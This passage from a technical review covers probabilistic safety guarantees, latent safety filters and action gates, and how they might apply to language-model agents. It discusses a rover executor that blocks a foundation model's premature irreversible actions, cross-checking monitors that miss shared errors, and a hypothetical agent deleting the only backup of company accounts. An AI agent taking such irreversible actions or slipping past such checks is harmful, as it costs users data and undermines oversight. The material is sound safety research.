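Testing the finished system avoids any assumption about its model, but a short test can't establish a very low risk. If each of $n$ independent trials has a violation with probability $p$, all of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the largest risk compatible with a clean record is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

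Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. About 300 stops without a collision support an upper limit of 1% on the risk, 3,000 support 0.1%, and three million support one in a million. A single collision raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so supporting 1% then takes around 470 stops in total.

Teams usually change the system after a collision and test again. If they repeat this until a version passes, the rule no longer holds for that version. A system with a collision risk just above 1% per stop passes a 300-stop test about 5% of the time, so a team that tries 14 such versions has an even chance of seeing at least one pass. Reporting the failed versions along with the successful one would show readers how many were tried.

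Trials on the same floor are not independent evidence about floors in general. If the vehicle makes ten stops on each of 30 floors without crashing, it could still crash every time on nearly 10% of floors. Testing on more floors would lower this figure, but more stops on the same 30 would not.

The rule also applies separately to each rare condition. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1% on a floor that accounts for 2% of stops, the designer needs about 300 clean stops on that floor, which would take about 15,000 stops in ordinary operation to collect. Physical knowledge can replace some of this testing. If engineers know that stopping distance rises steadily with slipperiness and load, they can test mainly on the most slippery floor with the heaviest load.

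### Hazards missing from the state

The vehicle discussed so far could record which floor it was on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tested what happens when the sensors miss the hazard. A robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. Its safety filter succeeded in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but failed 85% of the time with a colour camera alone.

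The same researchers had the robot tip an opaque bottle filled with rice. The colour-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor, the model made this mistake only once.

Ordinary accuracy can hide such a gap. A classifier that used colour images to judge whether the wax was too hot was right 87% of the time, probably because safe moments were more common. When safe and overheated moments counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 98% for the infrared classifier.

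A hidden variable can also distort records that seem to cover every action. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) gives an example where an action always keeps the system safe in one hidden condition but only 10% of the time in another. Suppose the action is braking late, the floor is dry in the first condition and wet in the second, and half of all floors are wet. Braking early is always safe. A human driver who can see the water brakes late on 90% of dry floors and 10% of wet ones.

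In the driver's records, late braking is safe 91% of the time. A planner that can't see the water and always brakes late would be safe only 55% of the time. The records contain plenty of late braking, so the density ratio is only 2, and the resulting bound on the collision risk is 9%, while the real risk is 45%. The bound fails because late braking is more dangerous for the planner than it was for the driver, who chose when to do it. More recordings of the same driver would still show 91%. A wetness sensor would fix the problem, and so would recordings in which the driver brakes late at random.

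Even with good sensors, an encoder can discard the information needed to detect a hazard. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) studies a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. Its example encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. Without friction, the cart's position and speed don't affect the pole, so a model can predict this internal state perfectly. In two runs, the internal states and actions were identical throughout and the prediction error stayed at zero, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor that sees only the internal state and the actions can distinguish these runs, however long its memory.

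Such a loss isn't always fatal. If the missing quantity dies away over time, or can reduce safety by only a limited amount, a margin can cover it. For a system with a learned control barrier function, Mootz and colleagues prove that the true safety margin $h$ satisfies

$$h(x)\;\ge\;-\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big),$$

provided that the barrier is correctly calibrated and the system starts where the model considers it safe enough. Here $\gamma$ is the model's largest prediction error, $L$ is how steeply the barrier can change, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which it lets the system approach the limit. The last term, $\bar D$, is the most that true safety can fall among states with the same internal state. Designers who test only prediction accuracy leave it out.

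To see whether training could reduce $\bar D$, the researchers trained 30 encoders normally and 30 with an extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the internal state. On a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, the median estimate of $\bar D$ fell from 0.80 to 0.03 with the extra requirement. After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 encoders trained this way had a region that the estimated bound marked as safe. None of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on the track had such a region. The two groups could not be told apart by prediction error. However, the extra requirement used the cart's true position during training, and a model that learns from images usually doesn't have access to it.

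### When safe and unsafe states look the same

If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same internal state in the world model, a safety filter has to accept the proposed action in both or refuse it in both. A filter calibrated to accept few unsafe actions will therefore refuse many safe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect using recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe.

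Two recordings almost never have exactly the same internal state, so the researchers group similar states and actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ unsafe ones, the overlap is

$$D_0\;=\;\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe actions that have an unsafe one in their cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions if it is to accept no unsafe action in the data. A cell with 90 safe actions and one unsafe one, for example, adds 90 unnecessary refusals. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, so it is mainly useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

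The test used a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. A block sits at a random place in the maze and appears only in the camera images. Each action is five pushes, and when the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the actions were unsafe.

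The researchers compared filters that used three different internal states. One came from the planner's own world model, which was trained without safety labels. Another came from a world model that also learned to predict the labels. The third came from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The researchers calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, speed and action, but the block was in a different place in each, so the action was unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the unsafe scene and accepts it in the safe one.

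| Internal state | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Pairs separated | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30% |
| Model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16% |

The filter using the planner's model rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The camera images showed the block, but the encoder left it out, so the two scenes in each pair had almost identical internal states. All three filters came close to the 2% target on average, but the one using the planner's model accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block.

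Some of the refusals must come from the small classifier that all the filters used, rather than the encoder. A filter that received the block's true position still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder did.

The planner then ran for 150 episodes with each filter, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them. The table gives goals reached as a share of those 109 episodes and contacts as a share of all 150.

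| Filter | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's model | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Model trained with labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder removed most wall contacts, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The other filters allowed even fewer contacts but often kept the ball from getting anywhere. These results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% bound applies to random actions like those in the data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to the planner's own proposals for future work.

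A separate encoder can recover only what the observations contain. If the block were outside the camera's view, the robot would need another sensor, or its operators would have to keep the maze clear of blocks.

### Limits that describe the wrong thing

A bound on violations covers only what the designer defined as a violation. In the maze study, the encoders and classifiers learned from earlier labels that counted contacts while braking but not during the pushes. The researchers evaluated the filters with corrected labels. If they had calibrated with the old ones, the 2% bound would not have covered contacts during the pushes.

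Many limits rely on a substitute for the real harm. The wax counted as too hot when its average brightness in the infrared image passed a threshold corresponding to 72°C, so a small hot spot could go unnoticed. The rice counted as spilled when more than five grains were visible. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but they give no guarantee to someone who needs to prevent every spill.

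Small errors in a definition can matter as much as errors in the model. Suppose the braking vehicle measures its distance to the wall from a sensor 0.3 m behind its front bumper. If it brakes when the sensor reads 9.16 m, it has only 8.86 m to stop. On familiar floors, its collision risk is then 4.3% instead of 1%, even though the model of stopping distances is exactly right. A larger margin would cover the missing 0.3 m, but it wouldn't help if the limit applied only to the wall and left out a person standing in front of it.

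A certificate may also describe something other than the system's behaviour, such as its training data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects recordings for training and certifies that the share of unsafe ones is below a limit. On a simulated swimming task, 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, below the limit of 25%, but an agent that learned to imitate them had a safety cost of 58.9, against a limit of 20.

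More data with the same labels would contain the same mistakes. Independent measurements of the real harm, such as damage reports for the vehicle or thermometer readings from the wax, can reveal them. People who know the task can also point out harms that the designer forgot, preferably before anyone calculates a probability.

### When no plan is safe enough

A limit that covers every plausible environment may leave the planner with no allowed action. If a stop could take up to 15 m and the room is 12 m long, the vehicle can't enter at full speed and be sure of stopping before the far wall. It would almost certainly stop in time on a familiar floor, but the planner can't show that the floor is familiar.

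Sometimes one of the rejected plans is safe. Suppose a planner has two routes and two plausible models. The left route is icy in one model, and the right route is icy in the other. An icy route has a 20% collision risk. Each route exceeds a 1% risk limit under one of the models, so the planner must reject both, although one of them has no ice. Lowering the confidence level until one model is excluded would let the planner choose a route, but it wouldn't make either route safer. A temperature sensor or a short test drive could show which route to take.

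In other cases, withholding a certificate is correct. On two tasks in *Certified Safety Curation*, even an agent that imitated only the truly safe recordings exceeded the cost limit of 25, with costs of 33 and 44. The method never issued a certificate for either task. Choosing differently among the same recordings couldn't have helped, so the designer would need new recordings or an easier task.

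A narrower operating domain can make a robust limit achievable again. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if the vehicle enters the 12 m room 11% more slowly, it can stop in that distance even on the worst floor. It has to slow down before the door, because if it enters at full speed it may not be able to stop in time.

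## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language model can serve as the planner, the world model or both. The agent receives a request in words, proposes an action such as running a command or sending an email, and often predicts the result itself. Its states are text, files and database records, and its actions are calls to software tools. These usually provide no numerical measure of how close the agent is to an unsafe state, as distance to a wall does for a robot.

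Suppose an agent has to delete a folder called backup-2019 to free disk space, while backup-2018 holds the only copy of a company's accounts. The safe command and the disastrous one differ by a single character, so the agent can't stay safe by keeping some distance from the bad command. Neural networks can turn text into vectors and measure the distance between them, but the vectors for these two commands would probably be close together. A safety radius in that space means little unless someone shows that nearby texts have similar consequences.

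| Method | What it needs | With text and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint tightening, tubes, Lipschitz bounds, Wasserstein balls | A distance | Works for money, time or disk space, but rarely for text |
| Control barrier functions, CVaR | A graded measure of safety or damage | Works if someone can score severity |
| Chance constraints on sampled runs, clean test records | A count of failures | Works if a test can recognise a failure |
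| Reweighting of old records | Action probabilities | Language models supply them, but the ratios multiply |
| Conformal prediction | A score and exchangeable cases | Works, as in robots that ask for help |

Reweighting soon becomes unreliable on text. If a new version of an agent is 1% more likely than the old one to produce each of the 500 words in a recorded run, the run's weight is about 145.

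Counting failures is simpler, and the rule of three applies unchanged, but the test has to detect the failures. A program can check whether a folder still exists more easily than whether an email misled a customer. If the checker catches only half of all violations, 300 runs with none detected support an upper limit of 2% on the violation rate, instead of 1%. The designer can measure the share caught only on violations already recognised, and a second language model used as the checker may miss the same ones as the agent.

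### A gate for actions that can't be undone

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, don't need a measure of distance, because they sort actions by whether a robot can undo them. In their simulation, a rover maintains an outpost near the Moon's south pole. A foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots, plans the rover's repairs and deliveries. A separate program, the executor, describes the outpost with about 360 statements, such as whether a unit has power, and marks each one true, false or undecided. It bases these marks only on trusted initial facts and measurements, not on the planner's claims or the inventory list, which may be wrong.

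The executor lets the rover try a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false, but allows an irreversible action only if every precondition is known to be true. The two irreversible actions are pulling a module out of a powered unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks in place. If a precondition is undecided, the executor finds the quickest measurements that would settle it. Pulling out a module also needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes and has to arrive before Earth sets. If approval is refused or the answer can't arrive in time, the run ends in a certified hold. Huang and colleagues prove that no policy relying only on verified knowledge could then carry out the blocked action before the mission ends.

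Their main theorem guarantees that no irreversible action starts with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes. It holds if the trusted initial facts are true, actions change only what their descriptions list, conclusive measurements are correct, and nothing else changes between the last reading and the action. Another theorem guarantees that every run ends in success or a certified hold, but only if the planner always finds a valid plan when one exists, which nobody can prove of a foundation model.

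In 21,000 simplified trials with correct measurements, the rover took no hazardous action, even when every inventory entry was false. Under a looser rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe, it took a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. These trials used a conventional search program as the planner and satisfied the main theorem's assumptions, so they mostly test whether the executor implements the rule correctly.

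The researchers also ran the foundation model 58 times in a detailed physics simulator. The model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. With the looser rule, the rover took eight hazardous actions in 36 runs. Of the 58 runs, 48 succeeded and four ended in a certified hold, three because Earth refused approval and one because the planner requested it 107 seconds too late.

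### When the declared model is wrong

In six of the sixteen missions, the executor's statements left out the cause of the fault. For example, a closed shutter made a unit overheat, so it tripped again after every reset, even though all the declared preconditions for a reset were true. The completion theorem no longer applied, but the foundation model worked out the cause, and all 18 standard runs of these missions succeeded without a hazardous action. Engineers had to revise the procedures written in advance before those procedures could complete any of the six missions.

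The missing causes affected only whether a repair would last. If a missing cause had made an irreversible action dangerous, the executor could have allowed the action, because it checks only the preconditions it has been given. Huang and colleagues didn't test this case, or one where an action is wrongly declared reversible, but something similar happened by accident. They class picking up and putting down objects as reversible because the normal results can be undone. In five runs, however, an object ended up where the rover couldn't pick it up, and the mission failed.

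Wrong measurements weakened the protection gradually. No hazardous actions occurred in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. At a 5% error rate, two trials in 1,000 had a hazardous action, and at 10%, four did. The rover's own error rate in the physics simulator was 0.7%. However, the trials drew each error independently, so they don't cover a faulty camera that misreads every label.

A similar gate could let a software agent freely move folders to a recycle bin, but allow permanent deletion only after confirming that another copy exists and that the owner agrees. Many such checks are quick and exact in software. But a tool that runs any command the agent types has no fixed list of effects, so the designer would first have to replace it with narrower tools.

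### Checking one prediction against another

A language model may plan its next steps as if an action had worked when it didn't. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, check the language model's predictions against those of a small neural network trained on real outcomes. Their tasks consist of linked subtasks, each with a status such as pending or completed, and both models predict which subtasks an action will change. Agreement is the number of changes that both predict divided by the number that at least one predicts. If the language model predicts changes to subtasks 3 and 7 and the network predicts a change only to 3, agreement is one half. When agreement is low, the language model has to reconsider its prediction or its action.

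Let $\alpha$ be the probability that this check catches a wrong prediction and $\beta$ the probability that the revision then corrects it. If revision never makes a correct prediction wrong, the error rate for a given action is multiplied by $1-\alpha\beta$. As with a monitor and a fallback, the check does not catch a mistake that both models share.

Song and Cai count a wrong predicted status or an invalid action as an error. They calculate that the probability of at least one error in ten steps is 97.8% for an agent that replans without the network and 75.3% for one that uses it. This assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If they are not, the second figure could be anywhere from about 16%, if the errors all fall in the same runs, to 100%, with the same error rates per step. Song and Cai claim no guarantee for whole trajectories.

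The percentages come from a program that imitates a language model's behaviour, which Song and Cai calibrated on only five real runs. In live tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the share of wrong status predictions fell from 17.6% to 3.5%. The agent completed every task with or without the network, so the wrong predictions didn't cause any task to fail. None of the tests included a safety limit, and a wrong prediction can matter far more if the next action deletes something.

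### Recovering when a plan breaks

Recourse doesn't need a distance either, only corrections that will be available later. *Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that run on several unreliable devices. Its controller, WorldMPC, decides where each part of the work runs, when to save a copy of the agent's progress, and where to resume after a failure. Saving a copy uses memory and bandwidth now and helps only if a device fails.

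Recovery must also account for what the agent has already done to the outside world. If an agent crashes just after sending a payment, repeating the step could pay the bill twice. Chen and colleagues therefore require a system that is unsure whether an irreversible action took effect to find out before it repeats the work.

At each planning step, WorldMPC simulates up to four candidate plans, four times each. On real hardware, it finished 77% of requests on time, compared with 65% to 68% for four simpler schedulers. These percentages are consistent with 96 requests per method, in which case WorldMPC's lead over the best competitor was nine requests and could be due to chance. In the main synthetic test, WorldMPC fell back on a simple scheduling rule in 86% of its planning calls. In a separate experiment, giving it more planning time roughly halved the fallback rate.

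WorldMPC maximises the share of requests finished on time and sets no limit on harm. A designer could add a limit by counting how many simulated runs cause harm, but this would require many more runs, because a plan that causes harm half the time still has a 6% chance of causing none in four runs.

When part of a plan fails, the agent can also change the plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, compares the value of three responses:

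$$
\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{repair}}&=V-\Delta(d)-c_R(d)-\sigma n\,\delta_R(d),\\
U_{\text{replan}}&=V-c_P-\sigma n\,\delta_P,\\
U_{\text{abandon}}&=W.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $V$ is the value of the best new plan, $\Delta$ is how much worse the repaired plan is, and $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the costs of repairing and replanning. The plan has $n$ remaining actions. Repair changes a share $\delta_R$ of them, and replanning changes a share $\delta_P$. Each changed action carries a penalty $\sigma$ because people or other agents may already rely on the old plan. $W$ is the value of giving up or handing the task to a person. The damage $d$ is the share of remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one.

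Repairing a plan becomes less valuable as the damage grows, while the values of replanning and abandoning stay the same, so the best policy is to repair below some damage threshold and replan or abandon above it. With Tewari's baseline numbers, the threshold is about 32% if there is no penalty for changing actions, and about 65% if each changed action loses 0.25 points in a task worth 40. The plan's structure also affects how far damage spreads. One broken action puts an average of 5.5 actions in doubt, including itself, in a chain of ten, but only 1.5 in five separate chains of two.

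If replanning uses almost no resources and $\sigma$ is zero, the best policy is to replan at nearly every disturbance. This would be awkward for a safety system, because each new plan must be checked and may need fresh approval. Tewari's values include no safety limit, so a designer would have to exclude dangerous plans before making the comparison.

Tewari proved these results and checked them numerically, but did not run any agents. The results broadly match those from Yuan and colleagues' benchmark of travel-planning agents, which Tewari cites. In that benchmark, repair preserved 86% to 92% of an itinerary, compared with 57% to 65% for replanning. Replanning had the higher success rate only when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest model did the planning.

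### Guaranteed safe AI

The rover's executor blocks only hazards that someone listed in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much broader approach with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof can be probabilistic, showing that the risk of harm, as the specification defines it, stays within a limit under every plausible world model. This is a robust chance constraint with a proof, and the Bayesian harm bound of Bengio and colleagues is one way to choose the set of models.

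One objection is that the world is too large and complicated to model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more complete rules and measurements than anyone has, especially for living things. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, answered critics in 2025. She and her co-authors argue that a model can cover one task and leave out most detail, as long as it includes every outcome that could matter. For example, the engineers' 15 m limit covers stops on every floor without describing any of them. But a model this cautious may leave the planner with no permitted action.

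Size is also a problem for the verifier, because nobody can yet prove much about how a neural network with billions of parameters will behave. The verifier can instead check the network's output, such as a plan or a program, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The rover's executor shows that this can work on a small scale, because its safety theorem holds without any assumptions about the foundation model.

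Accuracy is harder to deal with, because the proof is only as reliable as the world model. The proposal's supporters would include uncertainty in the model, watch for observations that contradict it, and switch to a fallback when they appear. But an agent that deletes the wrong folder may not observe a contradiction until someone looks for the accounts that were in it, which is too late for the fallback to prevent the deletion.

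Critics also doubt that anyone can write down what counts as harm. Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, and that work can start with narrow tasks where serious harms are measurable. This is plausible for a power grid or a rover. For an assistant that writes to people, the specification would have to define things like deception, and the world model would have to predict how readers respond.

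Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme on this approach, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. The 2026 studies supply parts of what the approach needs, but none proves a bound on the probability of harm from a general language-model agent. The lunar system comes closest, but it has a hand-written model and two irreversible actions, and its proof holds only if the measurements are correct.

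Writing such models by hand would be slow for larger tasks. In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write code for an environment's fixed rules and help design a probabilistic model of its random quantities, such as customer numbers. They then used recorded data to correct both the code and the probabilistic model. In a simulated coffee shop, a planner using the resulting model finished 50 days with an average budget of 9,951, compared with 4,853 when the model predicted each random quantity separately.

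People can inspect a model like this, and the researchers found a false link between the coffee and milk stocks in theirs. But they scored planning by money earned, not by safety. The generated code also determines which actions are possible, and it can be too strict or too permissive. Either mistake costs a coffee shop some profit, but a precondition that is too permissive in a gate like the rover's could allow an action that nobody can undo.
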